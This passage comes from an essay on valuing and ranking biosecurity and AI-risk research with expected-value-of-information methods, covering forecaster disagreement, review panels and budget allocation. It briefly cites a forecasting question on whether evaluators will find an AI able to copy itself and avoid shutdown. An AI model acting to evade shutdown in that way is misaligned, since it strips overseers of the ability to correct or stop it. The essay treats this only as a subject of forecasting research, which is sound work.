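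*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for assessing misuse risk at RAND. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales before, during and after a project. The scores place the project in one of four categories, from no risk, where it can proceed freely, to critical risk, where RAND may stop it. The procedure is practical, but a funder can't subtract a category from an EVSI. The funder would need to ask the same reviewers how much they think releasing the information would change the probability of an outbreak, even if their answers covered a wide range.

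Reviewers will disagree about how much to publish. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collected the views of 11 biosecurity experts, one of whom wanted information shared more widely while another would disclose it only when absolutely necessary. If every reviewer must be satisfied, the most cautious one effectively decides. A speaker at the National Academies workshop said this happened to a report by Microsoft and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience. Averaging the reviewers' estimates of harm would give each reviewer some influence but none a veto. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend concentrating on abilities that could lead to a pandemic, and using "a scalpel rather than an ax". For a trial, that would usually mean publishing the success rates and methods of analysis while withholding a few transcripts.

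The people who decide what to withhold also need oversight. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee for each restriction, made up of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, all of whom sign the decision publicly. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new. Each restriction would also have a date or condition for reconsidering it. Such reviews suit trials of AI models particularly well, because some details will stop being hazardous once they are common knowledge.

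## Can the calculation be trusted when experts disagree so widely?

The value of a study depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand, and experts' estimates of that differ widely. When Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, a quarter of the forecasters put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The example programme would lose almost $2.5 billion a year at 0.005% and gain $2.5 billion a year at 1%.

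Counting only the better forecasters doesn't narrow the disagreement much. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the Active Site trial's results, the middle half of the estimates still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. It is also unclear how well a good record on short-term questions predicts accuracy about rare catastrophes. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more about this as questions about 2030 are settled.

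A calculation built on such inputs can look far more exact than it is. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this objection to forecasts of human extinction, calling them speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a detailed model of bioterrorism risk. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized it for mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models and a level of detail "far exceeding existing data".

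It is better to answer this doubt by working out how the result changes across the beliefs people actually hold than by giving the usual reply, that a funder who refuses to calculate still relies on a guess. The usual reply is true, but people may trust a guess too much once someone has turned it into a figure of $160 million.

### How the value changes with the starting belief

In the invented two-state case, the annual risk is either 0.1% or 1.0%. Let *π* be the probability that it is 1.0%. In billions of dollars, the value of perfect information for one year's decision is

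$$\text{EVPI}(\pi) = \min\left[2.5\,\pi,\; 2.0\,(1-\pi)\right]$$

The first term applies when the programme is off, and the second when it is running.

| Probability of high risk | Mean risk | Choice without a study | EVPI | EVSI of the rule-in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | Do not act | $50 million | $0 |
| 5% | 0.15% | Do not act | $125 million | $0 |
| 20% | 0.28% | Do not act | $500 million | $190 million |
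| 44.4% | 0.50% | Either | $1.1 billion | $667 million |
| 60% | 0.64% | Act | $800 million | $270 million |
| 90% | 0.91% | Act | $200 million | $0 |

Information is worth most to people who can barely decide and little to those who are confident either way. As confidence grows, the value of a real study falls faster than the value of perfect information. The rule-in study is worth nothing to anyone who puts *π* below about 10% or above about 71%.

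The forecasters with the lowest estimates have little reason to pay for research on this decision. At a risk of 0.005%, the expected cost of the $1 trillion outbreak is $50 million a year. The programme would prevent half of that, so even perfect information can't be worth more than $25 million a year to them. Their current estimate must also equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the research, so they can see at most a 1% chance that the research will raise their estimate to the 0.5% threshold.

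The value of information is harder to estimate for someone who answered 1%, because the survey doesn't show how sure they were. Someone certain that the risk is 1% would pay nothing for information. Someone who thought the risk was equally likely to be zero or 2% would also answer 1%, but perfect information would be worth $1.25 billion to them.

Disagreement can also make information valuable to a funder even if every expert is certain. Suppose one trusted adviser insists the risk is 0.005%, another insists it is 1%, and the funder thinks they are equally likely to be right. Neither adviser would pay anything for more evidence, but perfect information would be worth about $1.24 billion to the funder.

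A single figure for a study's value is still unreliable, because a small change in the assumed risk can change it greatly. If the mean risk is 0.3%, the forecasters' median before they learned the trial's result, the rule-in study is worth $233 million. If it is 0.2%, their median afterwards, the study is worth $17 million, slightly less than its invented cost of $20 million. Nobody can tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.3% risk for an event this rare, so a funder shown only one of these values would be misled.

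A range of beliefs is easier to defend than a single estimate. The rule-in study is worth at least $20 million to anyone who puts *π* between about 11% and 70%. Most people could say whether their belief falls in that range, even if they couldn't choose between 20% and 30%.

Even when everyone agrees on the inputs, an average can hide how often a study will be useless. *Beyond expected values* (Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of testing a site for disease before moving frogs there. The test adds about ten frogs on average, but has a 40% chance of making no difference. By the same measure, the rule-in study has a 78% chance of changing nothing when *π* is 20%, and the repeat of the Active Site trial has a 90% chance on the assumed probabilities. A funder with many grants can accept those odds, but an official who has to defend one study to a committee may not, and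 should see both the average benefit and the chance of no effect before agreeing to pay.

### Valuing information without choosing one probability

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) addresses cases where the evidence supports a set of probabilities but gives no good reason to pick one. An analyst can either calculate the ordinary value of information for every probability in the set and report the range, or specify a rule for making decisions under such a set and calculate what information is worth to someone who follows it.

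Iskandar's main example compares standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy with a treatment that reduces them. Twelve combinations of assumptions about the treatment, hospital admissions and deaths were defensible. Under one reference combination, the EVPI was £329 per patient. Across the whole set, including mixtures of the 12, it ranged from £84 to £514, and which treatment was better also depended on the assumptions.

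The range shows which conclusions depend on the choice of probabilities. If research is worthwhile only when the EVPI exceeds £50 per patient, it meets that threshold under every probability in the set. If the threshold is £800, it never does. If the threshold is £250, the reference EVPI of £329 is clearly high enough, but other defensible assumptions would put the EVPI too low.

The top of the range is easy to miss because, as Iskandar proves, the highest EVPI may occur at a mixture of the set's extreme points, although the lowest always occurs at one of them. None of the 12 combinations had an EVPI above £349, and the £514 came from a mixture of two of them at which the treatments were equally good. Similarly, a funder in the example programme who consulted only the most relaxed adviser, at 2%, and the most worried, at 90%, would calculate EVPIs of $50 million and $200 million, and would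 miss that a probability between theirs could give an EVPI of $1.1 billion.

For the second approach, Iskandar mostly uses a cautious rule, which judges each option by its worst average result across the set. In the chemotherapy example, perfect information was worth £189 per patient under this rule. That figure lies inside the range of ordinary values, but the cautious value can also fall outside it. Suppose one option gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, a second option does the reverse, and nothing is known about which state is more likely. The worst average for either option is a loss of 1, while perfect information guarantees a gain of 1, so the information is worth 2 under the cautious rule. The ordinary EVPI is at most 1, whatever the probabilities.

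Cautious officials must also decide which loss they want to limit, because that choice can reverse their decision about the programme. Suppose the government will say only that *π* is between 2% and 90%. A treasury official who wants to be sure that the programme doesn't waste money would leave it off, because at 2% it loses $1.9 billion a year on average. A health official who wants to limit the worst total cost, counting both the outbreak and the programme, would run it, because at 90% that cost is $9.1 billion a year without the programme and $7.05 billion with it. Perfect information is worth $50 million to the treasury official and $200 million to the health official.

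For most funders, the range is the more useful of the two. If a study's net value is positive under every defensible belief, the funder can stop arguing about probabilities and pay for it. If the value is positive under some of those beliefs and negative under others, the funder knows which disagreement to look into. The cautious rule suits a public body that must justify its spending to people with very different views, but it can lead to very little research. Under that rule, adding even one adviser who is certain the risk is negligible would reduce the treasury official's value to zero.

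Both approaches still require someone to decide which beliefs belong in the set. Iskandar accepts this and recommends ordinary averaging when there are defensible weights for the competing views.

### Is agreement worth paying for?

If expert disagreement is such a problem, a funder might pay for research that reduces it. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions whose answers would reduce disagreement about whether AI could cause human extinction.

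For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI, about which events would most change their estimates of that risk. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight top forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites.

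The scores were still low. Learning the answer to the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average. A question about whether pathogens capable of causing extinction would become feasible scored 1.4%, and the best question from the websites scored 0.3%. Because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were snap judgements, the ranking of the questions is much less certain than the general finding that careful interviews produce better questions.

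McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures changes in belief, not improvements in decisions. A large change in belief can leave a decision no better. Two officials who put the outbreak risk at 0.01% and 0.3% disagree by a factor of 30, yet neither would run the example programme. Bringing their estimates together would score well on the measure without improving this decision. Two others at 0.45% and 0.55% nearly agree, but only one of them would run the programme.

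In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

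Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to a question would be expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Answers to some questions would be expected to widen the gap.

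*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that no single question is likely to do much better, because if one existed, the two sides would already disagree less. The sides also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour. Something similar may be true in biology. Another trial of novices could persuade someone who doubts that beginners can do the work, but it would do little to sway someone who thinks hardly anyone wants to try.

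Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In the survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which may be more useful to a decision-maker than a compromise.

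Agreement does have value when several people must approve a decision. Suppose the example programme needs the consent of two officials, one who puts *π* at 20% and one who puts it at 5%. An alarm from the rule-in study would persuade only the first. By the first official's estimate, the study is worth $190 million if that official can act alone and nothing if the second can block the programme. Now suppose better methods cut the study's false alarms from 10% to 4.5%. An alarm would then be barely enough to persuade the second official too, and the study would be worth $278 million by the first official's estimate. The improvement is therefore worth $88 million if the first official can act alone and $278 million if both must agree.

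A funder should therefore pay to persuade sceptics when their consent is needed, and the best way may be a study with fewer errors. Agreement is worth much less when it comes from people copying one another. The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after the Active Site trial, but this may be partly because they saw one another's forecasts. In the extinction debate, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be a sensible way to learn from people who know more, but it can also spread a mistake through a whole group.

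### Errors that a larger panel does not remove

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging them is as good as averaging this number of independent forecasters:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters' errors, the average of 77 forecasts is only about as informative as the average of two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but people who read the same news and the same few reports are unlikely to make independent errors.

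Experts may also share habits in answering surveys. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-examines an older survey of expert opinion and reports tests indicating large numbers of answers between 50% and 59%. People often say 50% to mean they have no idea, and surveying more of them would not add information to the average.

Errors in a model's factors can add up in the same way. If all six factors in a model like GovAI's were twice their true values, the estimated risk would be 64 times the true value. If each factor were equally likely to be double or half its true value, independently of the others, many of the errors would cancel, and the overall error would typically be about fivefold. A general tendency to overrate or underrate attackers would push several factors in the same direction.

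Studies can share flaws too. If the official who puts *π* at 5% saw alarms from two independent studies like the rule-in study, *π* would rise to 72%, enough to justify the programme. But if both studies would raise a false alarm for the same reason, such as a laboratory that made the work unrealistically easy, the second alarm would add nothing and *π* would stay at 27%. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in its debate over extinction. It had not asked how the answers to different questions were related, so it could not say how much people would change their views if several surprising things happened together.

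Some errors come from people with something to gain. An AI company may prefer a low estimate of the risk, while an organisation that runs safety tests may benefit from a high one. Even a careful funder can affect the inputs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for the extinction project, and its staff referred some of the worried participants. That doesn't show that those participants' estimates were wrong, but recruiting them differently might have produced a different gap.

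Grant applicants have a reason to make the decision look close. Raising *π* from 20% to 30% in a proposal for the rule-in study would increase its EVSI from $190 million to $385 million, and few reviewers would find 30% odd. Someone who wants the study rejected can argue that the danger is obviously small or obviously large, since either would make the study look pointless. A funder should get the starting probabilities from people who don't know which proposals depend on them, and ask applicants only for what they know best, such as their study's likely error rates.

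### When a ranking survives bad inputs

A funder choosing between studies may not need accurate totals. If the estimates of the programme's cost and the damage from an outbreak were both ten times too high, every EVSI would be ten times too high, and the studies would still rank in the same order. The funder might pay for a study that wasn't worth its cost, but it would still be the best one available.

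The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a similar distinction about the American government's bioterrorism assessment. It thought the assessment might help with some choices about how to respond to an attack, although others had questioned even that. But it said the assessment gave no indication of how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

In the example programme, the ranking of the two studies is much less sensitive to *π* than their values are. For any *π* between about 10% and 49%, the rule-in study is worth more than the rule-out study, even though its value varies from almost nothing to $667 million. Above 49%, the rule-out study is worth more, until both become worthless at about 91%. Two advisers who put *π* at 15% and 40% would therefore choose the same study, even though they would disagree about almost every figure in the calculation.

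An error is more serious if it moves the decision across its threshold, and leaving out a source of risk can easily do that. GovAI's model, for instance, excludes state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents. Suppose the example had left out similar risks, which add 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk in both states of the world, and the programme halves them too. With *π* still at 20%, the mean risk rises from 0.28% to 0.58%, and the government should run the programme from the start.

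| | Original example | With the omitted risks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without a study | Do not act | Act |
| EVPI | $500 million | $400 million |
| EVSI of the rule-in study | $190 million | $120 million |
| EVSI of the rule-out study | $0 | $200 million |

The EVPI changes by only a fifth, but the ranking of the two studies reverses. Neither study measures anything related to the omitted risks, so a reviewer who checked only the studies' own inputs would miss the mistake.

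A reader commenting on the essay AI as Normal Technology argues that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify a restriction, they are also too unreliable to show that it is unnecessary. The reader quotes the essay's advice to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. Stockpiling masks may be such a policy, but the advice doesn't settle what to do about a measure like the example programme, which loses money if the risk is low and saves a great deal if it is high. For such measures, a funder should recalculate the ranking with a plausible allowance for whatever the model leaves out, and distrust the ranking if a small allowance reverses it.

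## How would a funder rank competing proposals?

A funder may receive proposals that inform different decisions, go out of date at different speeds and create different hazards. Net value puts them all on one scale, in dollars. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Name the decision that the study could change, and who will make it.
2. Work out the decision threshold.
3. List the results the study might produce, with the probability of each and the estimate of risk that would follow it, and check that those estimates average to today's.
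4. Calculate the EVSI from the results that would change the choice.
5. Multiply the EVSI by the share that will survive ageing and by the chance that the decision-maker acts on the result.
6. Subtract the cost of the study and the expected harm from releasing its results.
7. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs and see whether the ranking changes.

The funder can drop a proposal at step 1 if nobody can name a decision the study could inform, or at step 4 if no likely result would change a decision.

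This calculation need not take long. In *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence*, Glynn, Gc and colleagues reduce the medical version to nine inputs that applicants usually report already, such as the number of patients and the cost and length of the study. Their example is a proposed trial of a new way to rehabilitate patients after shoulder surgery. A pilot trial had suggested that the new approach reduced pain and disability, but left a 22% chance that it made them worse. Settling the question immediately would prevent about 123,000 points of pain and disability over 20 years, on the scale the trial used. Because the trial would take four and a half years to report, the figure falls to about 88,000. The trial would cost £1.8 million, or £21 per point. The true cost per point would be higher, because the calculation assumes that the trial removes all the uncertainty. A funder can still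 compare the figure with those for other shoulder trials.

### Six invented proposals

Suppose a funder receives six proposals and decision-makers act on every result. The figures are invented, although the novice trial has the same EVSI as the repeat of the Active Site trial. Both laboratory trials keep 63% of their value, based on an eight-month wait and a twelve-month half-life. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

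| Proposal | EVSI | Share surviving | Hazard | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert laboratory trial | 300 | 0.63 | 60 | 10 | 119 |
| Repeat novice trial | 160 | 0.63 | 5 | 5 | 91 |
| Data on attempted misuse | 100 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| Rescoring stored transcripts | 30 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.3 | 25.7 |
| Forecasting panel | 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| New knowledge test | 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

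For the expert trial, the calculation is

$$0.63 \times 300 - 60 - 10 = 119$$

The expert trial ranks first even though its hazard is six times the next highest. The knowledge test is cheaper than the novice trial, but funding it would leave the public $2 million worse off.

The expert trial's lead depends heavily on the hazard estimate. The trial would lose first place if the hazard were about $88 million instead of $60 million. At $160 million, its net value would fall to $19 million and it would rank fourth, behind the transcripts. If each added 1-in-100,000 annual chance of an outbreak is valued at $10 million, hazards of $60 million and $88 million correspond to added chances of about six and nine in 100,000, which reviewers are unlikely to be able to tell apart.

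The estimates also depend on how quickly the laboratory results go out of date and how likely anyone is to act on them. If the results had a half-life of six months, they would keep only 40% of their value. The misuse data would then rank first at $80 million, followed by the novice trial at $54 million and the expert trial at $50 million. The expert trial would be a net loss if the chance of anyone acting on it were below 37%, because its hazard would remain even if no one did. The novice trial would break even at about 10%.

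So the novice trial and the misuse data are safer choices than they appear in the table, and the expert trial is a riskier one. Before rejecting an expert trial with a hazard of $160 million, the funder should ask for a safer design. If using harmless substitute tasks brought the hazard back to $60 million but reduced the EVSI by a fifth, the net value would be $81 million, and the trial would narrowly rank second.

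### Spending a fixed budget

A funder with $10 million shouldn't simply start at the top of the table. The expert trial would use the whole budget and yield $119 million.

A common alternative is to pick studies by net value per dollar. The transcripts yield about $86 per dollar, the panel $31 and the novice trial $18, so the funder would choose those three, for a total net value of $132 million. That leaves $4.2 million of the $10 million budget, too little for the misuse data. Funding the novice trial and the misuse data instead would use the whole budget and yield $171 million, if their values add. Only 13 combinations without the knowledge test fit within the budget, so the funder can check them all.

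It should also ask for slightly more money. Another $0.8 million would also pay for the transcripts and the panel, raising the total to $212 million. When a research budget is fixed, a study can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor choice, because the same money could have bought something better, as Claxton points out in *Value of information analysis*, a set of slides on British experience with the method.

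The values may not add, however, when two studies inform the same decision. Take two independent copies of the rule-in study, each worth $190 million to the example government when it gives the high-risk case a 20% probability. Two alarms would raise that probability to 92%, and the government should act. One alarm out of two would leave it at 37%, below the 44% needed. The two studies together are therefore worth, in billions of dollars,

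$$0.098 \times 2.5 - 0.008 \times 2.0 = 0.229$$

Here 0.098 is the chance of two correct alarms and 0.008 is the chance of two false ones. The two studies together are worth $229 million, so the second adds only $39 million.

The novice trial and the misuse data could overlap in the same way, because the chance of success and the number of attempts both affect whether the example programme is worth its cost. If the overlap removed more than about $39 million from their combined value, funding the novice trial with the transcripts and the panel would look better. But the studies in that set probably overlap too, because rescoring old transcripts and running a new novice trial address much the same question.

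Studies can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as with the success rate and the attempt rate when the example programme cost $3.0 billion a year. The safest approach is to calculate one EVSI for each affordable combination, as if it were a single study. Wang and colleagues do something similar when they calculate the upper limit on the value of medical research. To value learning both a treatment's average effect and which patients benefit, they compare knowing both with knowing neither, instead of adding two separate values.

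### Which study should come first?

Overlapping studies are often better run one after the other. If the first rule-in study raises no alarm, the second cannot change the government's decision, so the funder needs the second only if the first raises an alarm, which has a 22% chance. At $20 million per study, waiting cuts the second study's expected cost to $4.4 million. But if each study takes eight months and results have a twelve-month half-life, the delay to the second study costs about $9 million. Waiting still leaves the funder about $6.5 million better off.

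A cheap pilot can also show whether an expensive or hazardous trial is worth running. Suppose the expert trial's $189 million of surviving value is the average of two equally likely cases, $348 million and $30 million. In the $30 million case, the trial would lose $40 million after subtracting its cost and its hazard, which is the larger of the two. A $1 million pilot that revealed which case was true would let the funder cancel in time, raising the expected net value from $119 million to $138 million.

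That calculation assumes the pilot causes no delay. If the main trial had to wait three months for it, the expected net value would be about $110 million, less than with no pilot. With a twelve-month half-life, this pilot is worth running only if it delays the trial by less than about two months. The funder should therefore run the pilot while the trial team recruits and trains its staff.

A pilot can also help a funder choose the design of the larger study. *Expected Value of Sample Information* (Flight, Julious and colleagues, 2021) used data from a pilot trial to compare the value of five possible designs for the full trial, including some that could stop early.

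The most direct way to decide when to stop collecting data is to compare the value of more data with its cost. Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, describe trials that stop recruiting when another pair of patients is no longer worth paying for. Before the trial starts, the researchers calculate how far the running estimate of a treatment's value must move from zero to justify stopping. That threshold depends on the cost of each patient, the number of people the decision will affect and the wait for results.

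Forster, Brealey and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective clinical trial design*, applied this rule to a finished British trial that had compared two treatments for broken shoulders, surgery and a sling. Recruitment would have stopped after 107 pairs of patients instead of 125. In simulations using the trial's data, the average sample was 38% smaller and the trial reached the same recommendation 92% of the time. But the saving was only 13% of the budget, because many costs did not depend on the number of patients.

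Across three such reanalyses, the 2025 paper reports gains in expected net benefit of about 0.2%, 0.3% and 6.7%. These gains are modest, and the largest came from a speech therapy trial that the method made about 75% bigger, so saving money is a poor main reason to adopt a stopping rule.

For a laboratory trial of AI, reporting sooner may matter more. Suppose a novice trial needs 12 successes among 77 people to reach the 15% that would justify the example programme, and only two of the first 50 succeed. At least ten of the last 27 would then have to succeed, which would happen less than 1% of the time even if the true success rate were 15%. The team could stop there and report while the models were still fairly new. Stopping early works only if people start at different times, as they would in the continuous trial that METR proposed.

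The funder and the decision-maker should agree in advance on what follows each result. For this trial, they might agree that fewer than 12 successes ends funding for repeats with models of similar strength, while 12 or more leads to a private briefing and an independent check of the finding. The funder also needs this agreement to choose the right study size, which depends on what evidence the government would accept. Claxton's slides discuss a trial of steroids for head injuries, which stopped early with 10,060 patients. The EVSI suggested that a smaller trial, reporting sooner, would have saved more lives. But if doctors would change their practice only after a very convincing result, a larger trial would have been better.

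### Payback, scores and panels

Prospective payback of research is a simpler method that values a study by how it would change what people do. The analyst imagines a favourable, an inconclusive and an unfavourable result, and assumes how practice would change after each. The study's value is the difference between the expected outcomes with and without it, minus its cost.

*A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research* (Andronis, Billingham and colleagues, 2016) applied both methods to two British proposals for cancer trials. For payback, it used the PATHS model, which Townsend, Buxton and Harper developed in *Prioritisation of health technology assessment. The PATHS model* (2003) to judge research before a funder commits to it.

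| Trial | Grant requested | Net value from EVSI | Net value from payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | £0.34 million | £9.0 million | £1.9 million to £2.4 million |
| Prostate cancer | £2.54 million | £0.55 million | £1.5 million to £3.3 million |

Both methods supported funding both trials, but they would not rank them the same way. The lung trial has a much higher expected value of sample information (EVSI), while the two trials' payback ranges overlap. Per pound spent, the lung trial ranks higher under either method.

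The difference comes partly from what each method assumes about how widely the results will be used. The EVSI assumed that every eligible patient would get whichever treatment looked better. The payback analysis more realistically assumed that use of the better lung treatment would rise from 50% to 75%, and found that the trial would not be worth its cost if use rose by less than 3.8 percentage points. Including the chance of being heeded, as in step 5 above, corrects EVSI in much the same way.

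Payback's main weakness is that analysts choose the probabilities of the results more or less arbitrarily. After an alarm from the rule-in study, the example programme gains $864 million a year on average. The chance of an alarm is 22%, but an analyst who assumed it was 50% would value the study at $432 million, more than twice its EVSI. Requiring later estimates to average to today's estimate prevents this mistake.

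Payback is also quicker, but most of the time goes into work that both methods need. Andronis and colleagues spent about six months per trial gathering evidence and building the model. The payback analysis then took up to two weeks, and the value-of-information analysis about six weeks. A funder would do best to combine EVSI's probabilities with payback's explicit forecast of what people will do.

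Some funders could use a weighted score instead, giving points for importance, feasibility, cost and so on. *Developing and validating a multi-criteria decision analytic tool* scored six cancer trials this way, and "unmet need" contributed the most points to four of them. This scoring has the same flaw as ranking research by burden of disease, since a study can score well even if no result would change a decision.

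In practice, most funders rely on panels. In *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, Andronis (2015) describes experts discussing how well proposals meet criteria such as scientific rigour and whether the team can recruit enough participants. More than 95% of academic medical research funding goes through peer review, according to *Registered report protocol*, a plan for a study of grant reviewing.

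Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports several estimates that put the reliability of one reviewer's score at around 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, though two other studies found much more agreement. If 0.2 is right, the standard formula for averaging scores gives three reviewers a reliability of 0.43, and reaching 0.8 would take 16 reviewers per proposal.

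Choosing different reviewers may not increase agreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another mostly had small associations with agreement.

Review panels seem least reliable near the funding cut-off, where their judgments matter most. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health that found better review scores went with more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that the scores identified the top 2% of grants but were almost no help in distinguishing between grants from the 2% to the 20% mark, the range where the cut-off usually falls. Citations are a poor measure of whether research improves a decision, so this is only indirect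 evidence against using panels to choose studies of AI and biology.

A panel can still estimate inputs the formula needs, such as how likely a team is to recruit 164 experienced biologists. The funder should ask reviewers for these estimates separately, before they discuss which proposal they prefer. If the estimates differ, the funder can check whether the difference changes the ranking.

### Has the analysis changed what funders do?

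The evidence from health research is discouraging. The most direct test took place at SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* reports that SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposals, saw estimates of their value and then scored them again. The scores changed for eight of the nine, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection.

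The changes also had little relation to the estimates. The proposal with the highest estimated value, $16.4 billion, had the worst score before the committee saw that estimate, and its score stayed the same afterwards. Nine proposals are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the results suggest that the committee was not using the estimates.

In a survey of 12 members, 42% supported adding the analysis to their reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Some investigators complained that it penalised trials of expensive drugs or rare cancers, so the analysts added per-patient figures and figures that excluded treatment costs. These were reasonable to show a committee, but ranking by them would ignore part of what makes a study worth funding. A biosecurity funder could face similar pressure to leave the hazard out of its analysis.

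Earlier British tests of the method include *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004). The SWOG researchers report that British committees found such results interesting but did not change their decisions. Claxton, one of the method's main advocates, called it an unfamiliar solution for people "who didn't think they had a problem".

Two cases are more encouraging. According to Claxton's slides, an analysis of group B streptococcus, an infection that can kill newborns, informed the commissioning of a very large trial. Glynn and colleagues report that the shoulder proposal, which included their rapid analysis, won funding from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research. Neither case shows what the funder would have done without the analysis, and both accounts come from people who developed the method.

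In a 2015 editorial, Minelli and Baio noted that bodies that approve treatments increasingly used value-of-information analysis, while organisations that commission research rarely did. Guidance has improved since then. Fenwick, Steuten and Knies (2020), in *Value of information analysis for research decisions*, set out good practice for a task force of health economists, with research funders among the intended readers. In January 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added value of information to the criteria for deciding whether a method of recruiting or keeping trial participants needs more study. That update adopts the method, but for a much narrower choice than dividing a research budget.

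Other formal methods have also had limited use. *Ethics and health research priority setting* cites a review of 2,145 research priorities that World Health Organization programmes set between 2002 and 2017, few of which came from a published method. The SWOG researchers think the obstacles are mainly cultural. Another obstacle is that a funder can't easily check whether the analysis led to better choices. Andronis points out that checking would mean waiting years for the benefits and then separating one study's effect from everything else that had changed.

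The time spent on analysis also matters, especially in a field that moves this fast. If a laboratory trial's value halves every twelve months, and a funder spends six months building a detailed model before approving it, the delay alone would remove 29% of that value. It would be better to spend a week or two on a simple table, with most of that time going to the few inputs that could change which proposals win.
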